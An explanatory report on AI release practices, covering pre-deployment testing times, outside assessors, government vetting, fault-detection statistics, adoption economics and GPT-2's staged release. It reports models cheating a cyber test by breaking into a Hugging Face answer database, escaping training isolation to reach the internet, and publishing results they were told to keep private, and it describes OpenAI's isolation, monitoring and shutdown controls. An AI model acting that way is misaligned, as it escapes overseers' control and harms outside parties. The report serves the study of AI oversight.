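In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. As with GPT-6 Cyber, vetting customers would not have removed this risk. OpenAI has since cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

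OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a third case, involving a model trained to work on hard problems for long periods. At the internal stage, a limited group of employees used the model and saw new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. In one incident, the model published benchmark results it had been told to keep private, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*.

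This case is good evidence for widening access in steps, since a small group found problems that tests had missed. But it also shows that a model can pass the tests and still be unsafe to use, and this one affected the world outside the company while only employees had access.

All three accounts depend on what OpenAI chose to disclose or what journalists learned. They show that review can delay or change a release, but not how often it lets through a model it should have stopped. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* also reports that the additional monitoring raised computing overhead during development by 20%, and predicts longer waits between releases.

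### What outside testers get

Outside testers can check a developer's conclusions if they have enough time with the right version of the model. Developers disclose these details unevenly. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the writer miclchen collected the published figures, using an AI model for the research and checking some entries by hand. The table gives a selection, including tests by METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body.

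| Model | Launch | Tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | METR | About 1 week |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | September 2025 | UK AISI | Less than 1 week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (OpenAI) | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
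| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

According to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days are appropriate for testing most kinds of severe risk with most methods. Of the models in the table, only GPT-5 comes close. METR received a first version of the model on 10 July 2025, 20 business days before launch, and sent preliminary results six days before launch. Many models are missing from the table because their developers gave no figures, so the usual practice could be better or worse than the table suggests.

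Short tests are most likely to miss dangers that take time to find. OpenAI gave testers six months with GPT-4 in 2023 but sometimes less than a week with new models by April 2025, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, which cites the Financial Times. According to Windows Central's *This is a recipe for disaster*, an unnamed person familiar with the GPT-4 tests said that testers discovered some dangerous capabilities only two months in. OpenAI replied that it needed less time because it had automated some tests. Automation makes it faster to repeat a known test on a new model, but testers still need time to design a test for a danger nobody has examined before.

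Apollo Research received one version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later. It expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, and decided not to give a formal assessment. Anthropic launched the model on 5 February.

Testers often work on a checkpoint, a version of the model saved before training is finished. UK AISI had an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5. If the developer changes the model afterwards, the results may no longer apply. But differences between versions can be useful. GPT-4o's testers saw the model at several stages of its safety training, so they could compare its behaviour as the safeguards developed.

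Test results also depend on the safeguards in the version tested. According to Transformer, evaluations often use "helpful-only" models, which lack the protections of the public version. These show what an attacker could do if the safeguards failed, while tests of the protected version show how hard the safeguards are to bypass. A good review needs both, because poor safeguards may be enough for a model with weak dangerous skills but not for a highly capable one. Some testers can only send prompts and read the answers, which is the "black-box" access Google gave its outside testers for Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024.

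Removing the safeguards also creates a risk, because the tester must then contain a more dangerous model. OpenAI was running models without their usual protections when its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

### Assessors inside OpenAI

Two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face attack. They had two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as much worse than that of human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said the agents' output often missed key details or was wrong.

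In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside assessors "employee-like access". On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named four organisations:

- Apollo Research will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to examine the four claims about subversion.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed.
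- Transluce will spend six weeks on the quality and coverage of the tests OpenAI uses to check alignment after training.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models to help monitor training and correct faults. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

These assessors can see much more than a tester who has an almost finished model for a week. OpenAI says that, depending on the task, they may get source code, training data, monitoring records and unreleased models.

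Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that their access was still too narrow. She said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Her comments appear in HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of a story by the US broadcaster NPR. She thinks interviewing employees is important because they can tell outsiders what they are missing. Apollo's team may speak freely only to people OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

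OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can get official statements from OpenAI about things they learned informally.

The reply answers part of the objection, since an assessor who knows whom to ask for can request a meeting. But an employee who wants to raise a concern without telling the company has no obvious way to do so, and an assessor can't request a conversation about a problem that nobody has mentioned. Reading Slack would help, but it would also expose a lot of private and commercial information unrelated to safety.

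Two former OpenAI safety researchers made similar criticisms. Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, said that auditors need the same access as employees, rather than a contract for one specific job. Mikita Balesni recalled asking colleagues why OpenAI was negotiating over small improvements in access when Altman had already promised much more. According to thezvi, OpenAI had fired both, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during outside safety work. The firings give them a reason to be critical, but they also knew about the negotiations first-hand.

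OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assignment is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed. In October, METR had said that outside experimenters should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have.

The rules on publication are more favourable to the assessors. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Readers should therefore at least be able to see where evidence is missing. Transluce has less freedom and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

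Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright violations, argues that an investigation is not truly independent if the company has the final say over so much of it. For release decisions, what the assessments cover matters as much as their independence. Thezvi notes that none of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Transluce and OpenAI plan to hold a second Transluce assessment in early 2027, which is to include information on how test results affect decisions to release a model.

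### The US government's vetting in June 2026

Until June 2026, the developer had the final say on the releases described so far. That month, the US government began deciding who could use certain new models. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes how this happened.

Early in the month, President Trump signed an executive order creating a framework for reviewing the national-security risks of the most advanced models. The government could take up to 30 days to review a model before its public release. Developers would take part voluntarily, and the administration had yet to work out the details.

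Anthropic then introduced Claude Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos 5. Within days, the administration issued a directive that blocked foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic took both offline to comply.

On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol and, at the administration's request, limited access to about 20 government-approved customers. OpenAI said Sol did not cross the company's risk threshold but could pose unforeseen risks, especially when people combined it with other tools. It called the arrangement a temporary step towards wider release "in the coming weeks" and said government approval of this kind should not become the long-term default.

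Hours later, Anthropic said that the government had allowed Mythos 5 to return for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 stayed offline, although Anthropic had presented it as the safer version. This makes some sense if officials were mainly worried about who had access, since Mythos would go to a few known organisations and Fable to anyone. But it also left everyone else with neither version, even though Fable had stronger safeguards.

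Wider releases followed. By 1 September, GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's most advanced public model, according to CNA. Anthropic's Fable line also returned to general use.

Very little is public about the criteria. The order gave national security as the purpose of the review and set a maximum length for it. In late June the framework was still unfinished, and OpenAI had not named any of its approved customers. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Anthropic in a letter that its work on the government's concerns had "yielded significant progress", but other developers cannot learn from this what they would have to do. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that the administration was deciding "company by company" who got access, without any law, process or oversight.

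Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford University and chief product officer of an AI security company, disputed the grounds for the directive. He had reviewed an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, and found no risks beyond those of other publicly available models, including Chinese ones. If he is right, taking Fable offline did little to limit what attackers could do. The government did not publish evidence that would let outsiders check his view against its own.

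The vetting was also less voluntary than the order suggested. OpenAI agreed to the government's request two weeks after its main rival had lost two products because of a directive. Outsiders can't tell from this agreement whether a company could have refused and still released its model.

### Harm before release

All these reviews come too late if a model causes harm while the developer is still testing it. This happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was running a cyber test on a more capable unreleased model and on versions of GPT-5.6 Sol that lacked safeguards. The models cheated by breaking into a Hugging Face database that held the answers.

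No customer had access to these versions, so neither vetting nor a staged launch could have prevented the attack. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the attack in Transformer to a new aircraft that crashes on a test flight and hits people who were not passengers. California has since sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general describes the attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. Most launch reviews are meant to prevent a company from losing control of a released product, and these versions had not been released.

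Unreleased models carry other risks. An employee could misuse a version without safeguards, or an outsider could steal it. A model that helps write research code could introduce errors into the work on its successors. In October 2026 the UK's AISI wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that risks were now emerging earlier, during development, and that progress had outpaced several of the practices for managing them. The institute offered to help develop technical standards but did not seek to impose any.

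OpenAI's framework required safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level, and the company placed no model at that level until Astra in September. OpenAI had said in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May, that risk assessment "may take place" throughout a model's life, including during development. The models that attacked Hugging Face could therefore do serious damage before the strictest rule applied to them.

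After the attack, OpenAI paused much of its model development for two weeks and began to rewrite the framework. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, inside several layers of isolation. It regularly has teams of its strongest models try to break out, so that staff can find weaknesses first. OpenAI also monitors every internal deployment of a model that can use tools. If the monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet, the system stops the work automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

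OpenAI can also stop research models' output within 35 seconds of an instruction. The control is part of the system that runs the models, so each research team does not have to build its own. However, the harm a model can do also depends on how long it takes someone to notice a problem and give the instruction.

On 20 September a model in training got past the isolation and gained limited access to the internet. The isolation had also failed two months earlier, and OpenAI had since begun to tighten its controls. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reports. The speed and length of the halt suggest that the company took its new rules seriously.

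At the end of November OpenAI proposed tying the main checks to a model's capabilities instead of its launch (summarised in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, 2026). Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before taking a model past each of a series of capability thresholds, whether or not they planned to release it. OpenAI suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and making the first one depend on whether people can still monitor the models.

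The proposal relies on other developers accepting the same standards. OpenAI says it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals are as careful, and that its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. Its 2025 framework already allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to announce the change publicly and find that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

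## Theory: what a small release can reveal, and when going slowly pays

Before launch, reviewers can consider only the faults that someone has already found. One reason to start with a small release is to find more, and simple arithmetic shows how many such a release is likely to miss.

### The chance of seeing a rare fault

Suppose a fault occurs with probability p each time someone uses a model, independently of other uses. The chance that n uses all pass without the fault is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

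If 1,000 testers in a private beta each use the model 50 times, they will use it 50,000 times in total. For a fault that occurs once in 100,000 uses, the formula gives a 39% chance that it will appear during the beta, so the testers will probably never see it. If the developer then launches the model and the public uses it 100 million times a day, public use will match the beta's total every 43 seconds, and the fault will occur about 1,000 times a day.

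A beta that never shows a particular fault still limits how common that fault is likely to be. If the fault has probability p in each use, the chance of not seeing it in n uses is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n when p is small, which statisticians call the 95% upper bound. After 50,000 clean uses, the bound is about 1 in 17,000, so the developer can't rule out a fault that would occur 6,000 times a day after launch. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs on average once in 100,000 uses, the developer would need about 300,000 uses, six times as many as in this beta.

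A stage between the beta and the full launch helps. If the developer first opens the model to 1% of the public, the fault will occur about ten times a day and will almost certainly appear on the first day. If staff then need two days to fix it, it will occur about 20 more times, compared with 2,000 at full scale. The smaller stage limits the damage while staff fix the fault, though it doesn't make any single occurrence easier to notice.

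### Why real betas do better or worse than the formula

The formula treats 50 uses by one person like single uses by 50 people. But many faults depend on who is using the model, for example on their language, age or state of mind. Suppose a fault affects only one person in 10,000 but occurs in a tenth of that person's conversations. Its average rate is still 1 in 100,000 conversations, but the beta can reveal it only if at least one of the 1,000 testers is affected. The chance of that is just under 10%, compared with a 39% chance of seeing a fault that occurs at random. Adding testers would improve the odds, but having the same testers hold more conversations would hardly help.

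Testers also have to recognise the fault and report it. They will usually notice a crash, but false medical advice may look sensible to them. If they report only one occurrence in five, the original 39% also falls to just under 10%.

Misuse is harder still to observe, because people who plan to commit a crime have little reason to apply for a monitored trial. A beta whose testers are all honest security engineers could run for a year without showing how criminals would use the model. Short betas also miss slow harms, however many people take part. If a chatbot makes some users dependent on it over six months, a two-week beta will end too early to show it.

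Skilled testers who deliberately search for faults can do much better than the formula predicts. Suppose experts know roughly where a model is weak, so that one in 1,000 of their attempts triggers a fault that ordinary users meet once in 100,000 uses. Then 3,000 attempts, or 150 each by 20 people, give a 95% chance of finding it. But their success rate is a poor guide to how often the public will meet the fault, and they may search in the wrong place and find nothing.

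### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

An ordinary test records whether a model misbehaved, but not how likely it was to do so. A model's answers vary, so a query that it refuses almost every time may still produce a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from the same number of queries by estimating this chance, which they call the query's "elicitation probability". They estimate it by asking the same question many times or, with less computation, by using the model's own word probabilities to calculate how likely a particular harmful answer is.

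Much of the danger usually comes from the few queries most likely to produce a harmful answer, so Jones and colleagues study how the highest probabilities grow with the size of the sample. In an invented example, the worst of 100 queries has a one in a million (10^−6) chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 (10^−4) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The researchers found that it tends to shrink by about the same proportion with every tenfold increase in queries. The worst of 10,000 queries should then have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60. A developer could therefore expect harmful answers after launch even if testing had produced none.

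To make the forecast, the researchers convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly as that score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of queries. They expect a straight line because of extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

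They can then estimate the risk of the whole release. If the queries have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). This is the beta formula, except that each query can have its own probability. The overall chance can be high even when no single query is likely to produce a harmful answer. With 100,000 queries that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance, it is 63%.

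In the main experiments, the researchers tested requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. An AI model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers used up to 1,000 of them to predict the highest elicitation probability among as many as 90,000 others. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their predictions came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes and models, 72% did. Their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they give a developer false confidence.

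A forecast that is wrong by a factor of ten could still leave the developer with 100 incidents a month when it had prepared for ten. But even a forecast that rough is an improvement, because the beta in the earlier example could not distinguish a fault that would never occur from one that would occur thousands of times a day.

The forecasts are valid only if later queries resemble those in the sample. Jones and colleagues suggest collecting realistic queries from past use or small beta tests, but note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model and ordinary users may find new uses for it. The result also depends heavily on ten scores, which may be unusual by chance. The researchers checked forecasts up to about 1,000 times the sample size, but going from the 50,000-use beta to one day of public use would mean a factor of 2,000. They also tested single answers rather than agents that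 work for hours.

They propose repeating the forecast after launch, using real queries. This would suit a staged release because each stage would supply the data for predicting the next, so the developer would never have to extrapolate very far.

### Acemoglu and Lensman: waiting when damage may be permanent

Delaying a model's release deprives people who would have used it well, so even a good forecast is not enough to decide how fast to release it. Economists have studied this trade-off for AI adoption across a whole economy.

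Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a "disaster". Sectors that have already switched may then be unable to go back. Their example is schools, which might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after learning that the chatbots harm students.

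A sector should switch when this year's gain is greater than the expected loss. In simplified notation, with the new technology equally well suited to every sector, the condition is:

N − O > μλη × [O/(r − g) + (D − 1)N/(r − h)]

- N and O are the sector's yearly output with the new and the old technology. They grow at rates h and g, and h is higher.
- μ is the probability, on current evidence, that a disaster will ever happen.
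- λ is the rate at which it arrives if it is going to happen.
- η is the chance that the sector can't switch back.
- D is the yearly damage after a disaster, as a multiple of N. In the main case it is at least 1, so the damage cancels out everything the technology produces.
- r is the rate at which society discounts the future.

The left side is what the sector gains this year by switching. On the right, μλη is the current risk that a disaster happens and leaves the sector stuck. The brackets contain the loss from being stuck, which is all the future output of the old technology plus the damage in excess of what the new technology still produces. Dividing by r − g or r − h converts a growing yearly amount into a single present value.

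Each year without a disaster gives people more reason to think that none is coming, so μ falls. The new technology's advantage over the old one also grows. Eventually the gain exceeds the risk, first in the sectors where a disaster would do least damage and later in the others. Gradual adoption is best because it leaves fewer sectors stuck with the new technology if a disaster comes early.

Acemoglu and Lensman give an example with a 20% initial chance of disaster and an average wait of 20 years if one is coming. Half of the sectors that have switched would be stuck with the new technology, and the damage would be one to five times their output. If the old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, the best path takes about 40 years to reach full adoption. Adoption is especially slow at first, reaching about 3% of sectors after 20 years and 29% after 30, according to the formula.

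If the new technology grows faster, at 3.8%, full adoption should take longer, almost 60 years. Faster growth makes the technology more capable, so misuse can do more damage. It also makes the distant future more valuable compared with the present, so a few years of delay matter less. This result holds only if the damage is larger than the benefits. If the damage is smaller, gradual adoption is still best, but faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

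Private companies will usually move faster than this, because they bear only part of the damage they might cause. Adoption has been quick. The share of S&P 500 companies using AI in production or more deeply rose from 5% in 2022 to 21% in 2025, according to *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026). That doesn't prove they are moving too fast, since the 40-year path depends on guesses about the size and likelihood of a disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman urge caution in interpreting their results.

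### Gans: adopting faster in order to learn

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, reaches a different conclusion in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). His model has two periods. In the first, society chooses a level of adoption x between 0 and 1. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit b and, if the technology is harmful, a larger damage d. The initial probability that it is harmful is μ, and a discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, weights the second period.

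If the technology is harmful, the chance that society finds out in the first period equals x, the level of adoption, so it rises from zero when nobody uses the technology to certainty when everyone does.

Suppose first that society can reverse its decision. Full adoption in the first period has an expected value of b − μd. If the technology proves harmful, society drops it, and if not, society enjoys the benefit again in the second period. Adopting is therefore worthwhile when:

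b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b > 0

This is the same as μ < (1 + δ)b/(d + δb). (The manuscript prints a minus sign in the denominator, but its own inequality gives a plus.) If b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9, then without learning, society should adopt only if the chance of harm is below 25%. With learning, the limit rises to about 39%. At a 30% chance of harm, society expects to lose 0.2 in the first period but to gain 0.63 in the second, because it learns from the first period whether to continue.

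If society can't reverse adoption, it has to live with any harm it discovers, so caution becomes more valuable. With the same numbers, full adoption at once is best only if the chance of harm is below about 15%. At a 20% chance of harm, society should adopt about 69% in the first period and the rest later if no harm appears. Society still learns from use, so some early adoption can be right even for a slightly pessimistic planner. At a 26% chance of harm, the planner would start at about 47%, but would adopt nothing if learning were impossible.

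The two models reach different conclusions mainly because they make different assumptions about where knowledge of harm comes from. Acemoglu and Lensman assume it arrives with time, at the same rate whether everybody uses the technology or nobody does, while Gans assumes it comes only from use. He calls the first kind of learning "lab learning" and the second "learning by doing". When he puts lab learning into his model, learning is no longer a reason to speed up adoption. It either makes no difference to early adoption or, if the decision is permanent, can be a reason to delay it.

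Each assumption fits some harms better than others. A laboratory can test whether a model explains how to make a poison without letting anyone else use the model. Predicting whether students will lose the motivation to learn is much harder, because that depends on how schools, parents and students react. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's argument, adds misinformation and job losses to the harms that are hard to assess without real use. Acemoglu and Lensman say they chose their assumption for simplicity, though they think people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. They leave experiments in a few sectors to future work.

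### Speed limits that change with the evidence

In practice, people learn about a technology both from its use and from the passage of time. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model both in *Technology Speed Limits*. Scaling up and waiting each reveal information, but scaling up can't be undone and waiting postpones the benefits. Some side effects become visible only after the technology has operated at a certain scale for long enough, so a trial that is too small or too short would miss them.

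A company decides how fast to scale up, and a regulator can tax or restrict it. The company takes more risk than society would like, because it captures more of the gains or bears less of the harm. The regulator may also not know exactly what the company has learned or how reckless it is.

Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the regulator can protect itself best against the worst case with an "adaptive speed limit", which caps the size of the technology in each period and adjusts the cap as new evidence comes in. The regulator sets the cap by working out how fast it would go if it were in control and had only its own information. The company may always go more slowly. If it does, it has probably learned something worrying, and since the company is less cautious than the regulator, the regulator would want to slow down too. If the company has learned something reassuring, the cap still holds it back,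 and society loses some benefits.

They also prove that, when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, this is the only such policy that a regulator would still want to follow later. That matters because a company may ignore a rule if it expects the regulator to abandon it. Slowing down can also give people time to reduce the harm itself, for example through safety research or new laws, and the result still holds when they include this. They don't say where the limits should be, who should set them or how to enforce them.

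### From a whole economy to a single release

These models cover years or decades and have a planner who weighs everyone's gains and losses and makes the best decision. They don't describe a developer deciding whether to let another 10,000 people use a chatbot. A developer weighs mainly its own gains and losses, and it has competitors. If it waits while a rival releases a similar system, it loses sales and the public may face the same risk anyway.

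Their central questions still apply to a single release, and the first is how much of it the developer could undo. Going slowly is most valuable before publishing weights, because the developer can't take them back. Releasing a hosted model can also have irreversible effects, since switching it off doesn't return stolen data or make a user forget how to build a weapon.

The developer must also ask whether it learns from laboratory tests, from use or from waiting. More laboratory testing is the better choice if its own staff can find the danger that way, but if the danger appears only in ordinary use, another month of internal tests may delay the launch without making it safer.

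Gans's model and the beta formula differ most in how much a small release reveals. In Gans's model, a release to 1% of users has only a 1% chance of revealing a harm, while in the beta formula the chance of detection rises much faster at first. If a service has 100 million uses a day, releasing to 1% of users for one day is almost certain to produce a fault that occurs once in 100,000 uses. Gans notes that Guerreiro and colleagues (2023) modelled "beta testing" as a way to learn without real adoption. A private beta lies between that and real adoption, because a small number of real people use the model.

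The table compares a full release with a trial on 1% of users, using the same values as before (b = 1, d = 4, δ = 0.9). It assumes the trial takes up the whole first period and has a 95% chance of revealing any harm. Higher numbers are better, and releasing nothing scores 0.

| Chance that the model is harmful | Can the developer reverse the release? | Full release at once | 1% trial first |
|---|---|---|---|
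| 20% | Yes | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| 20% | No | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| 30% | Yes | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| 30% | No | −0.38 | 0.58 |

The trial is better in three of the four cases. It is worse when harm is fairly unlikely and the developer can undo the release, because holding a trial then means losing nearly a whole period of benefits. A trial that lasted weeks instead of half the life of the product would sacrifice much less and would probably be better in that case too. But if the harm appeared only at scale, the trial would reveal almost nothing and lose its advantage.

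Gans's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024) is compatible with this. He opposes a pause in AI development but calls for more small-scale experiments, to find harms while the damage can still be limited. His argument for faster adoption is against waiting without learning, and a well-monitored beta is one way to learn.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's result suggests that each stage should have a maximum size, which the developer should raise only when the evidence supports it. A timetable fixed in advance, with 1% in the first week and 10% in the second, limits the speed but is not adjusted for what people find. Outsiders may also have to set or check the limits, since the company in their model wants to go too fast.

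### Does staging add anything to good tests?

A developer that tests and safeguards its models well may not need to stage their release. If it has found a model's dangerous skills through testing, left a margin for error, built safeguards that resist attack and set up monitoring that catches abuse, a period of restricted access would reveal little and would keep useful tools from people who need them. The case against staging is stronger if the new model is only slightly better than those already on sale, since anyone who might use it to do harm could use an older one.

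The objection is partly right, because better tests make staging less valuable. If tests catch 90% of serious faults and a beta catches half of the rest, the beta reduces the share that reaches the public from 10% to 5%. If the tests catch 99%, the beta reduces it only from 1% to 0.5%, with the same delay.

But few developers could claim to have done everything on that list well. OpenAI's tests of its model for long tasks missed failures that employees then ran into during ordinary work, and the *International AI Safety Report* found that skilled attackers often get past safeguards. The claim that each release is only a small step was also more convincing in 2024 than in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra became the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cyber capability.

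Staging can limit what people do with a model as well as how many people have it. A developer can wait to offer fine-tuning, because customers who train the model further may weaken its safeguards. It can also try to keep customers from connecting the model to software that lets it work through long tasks on its own. This is hard to enforce when customers use the model through their own programs, so the developer can offer only a chat page at first. Such limits would probably not hold for long, but they might give the developer time to find the worst problems.

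The objection also assumes that a developer knows how good its tests are. A beta is one of the few ways to find out, because every serious fault it uncovers is one the tests missed. If several large, well-monitored betas in a row uncover none, the developer has some reason to shorten the next one. It should still be careful when the next model has a new capability, because a good record on older models is weak evidence about faults that only the new capability makes possible.

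## Early case reports: GPT-2, GPT-3 and DALL·E 2

Between 2019 and 2022, OpenAI released the text generators GPT-2 and GPT-3 and the image generator DALL·E 2 in stages because it thought people might misuse them. It published an account of each release. All three systems are weak by today's standards, so the accounts reveal little about the dangers of current models. They are useful mainly as a record of what one developer learned at each stage and how it decided to move to the next.

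### GPT-2: four sizes over nine months

GPT-2 takes the opening of a text and writes a continuation. OpenAI trained it in four sizes, measured in parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. The larger versions generally wrote more coherently.

| Release (2019) | Parameters | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A paper on the model |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes and a simple detector |
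| August | 774 million | A first report on the release and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a better detector |

OpenAI published the weights of each version of GPT-2, so it could control only when to release them. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, explain that the company was worried about fake news, impersonation in emails and automated abuse on social media. It released the weakest version first so that it could use what it learned to decide on the next. It also wanted to give researchers time to work on defences, and the public time to become more sceptical of what they read.

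Meanwhile, four research groups studied GPT-2 under agreements with OpenAI. Cornell University tested whether people believed the model's news articles, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon studied its biases, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how easily software could detect its text.

Under OpenAI's standard agreement, partners had to report on their research every four weeks and show the company any paper 30 days before submitting it. They needed written approval to publish, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, proposes that a neutral "staged release board", rather than the developer, should choose who gets early access. Auditors might otherwise worry that the developer would cut them off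 for sharing unflattering results.

### How convincing the text was, and how easy to detect

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of the technology group Politiwatch first tested articles that a person had picked from GPT-2's output. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, 72% of readers in one group found them credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles.

A propagandist could pick out the best articles too, but this would be slow. For a second study, Kreps and McCain therefore used stories that only a computer program had cleaned up. Each of the three largest versions produced 300 stories, all continuing the first sentence of a New York Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. For each version, 200 people read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, and the researchers combined these ratings into a score out of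 ten.

The average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest. The difference between the two largest was not statistically significant. OpenAI said in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that this small increase made it more inclined to release the largest version.

The comparison made sense, because the 774-million-parameter version was already public and OpenAI needed to know what a larger one would add. But a developer that compares each version only with the one before can approve several small increases that add up to a large one. The score rose by 0.84 from the 355-million version to the largest, more than four times the increase in the final step. The averages also don't show how good the best stories were, and a propagandist would be most likely to use those. Nineteen readers gave the largest version top marks on all three questions,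 and 14 did so for the 774-million version.

Readers often noticed mistakes but explained them away because the story seemed plausible. This suggests that fake stories with slightly fewer mistakes may not deceive many more people.

Software detected generated text more accurately than readers did. OpenAI's simple detector was right 88% of the time on text from the smallest version and 74% on text from the largest, compared with 50% for guessing. Its November detector, built from another language model, reached about 95% on the largest version. That was still below the accuracy of at least 99.9% that OpenAI had estimated in August a detector would probably need for practical use.

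For example, suppose a website receives a million posts, a machine wrote 1% of them, and the detector correctly classifies 95% of each kind. It will catch 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts, but it will also flag 49,500 posts written by people. With 99.9% accuracy, it would wrongly flag only 990.

The most worrying result came from the Middlebury researchers, who trained GPT-2 further on the writings of white supremacists, jihadists, Marxist-Leninists and anarchists. The model soon reproduced the vocabulary and arguments of each. Grover, an existing detector, missed most of the resulting text but almost never flagged human writing, so investigators would have reason to be suspicious even if it flagged only 1% or 2% of one network's posts.

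By November, OpenAI had evidence that GPT-2 could write convincing text, that extremists could adapt it and that detectors were unreliable. It still released the largest version, partly because people had found good uses for the smaller ones, such as code completion, and partly because hardly anyone seemed to be misusing them.

### Why OpenAI saw so little misuse

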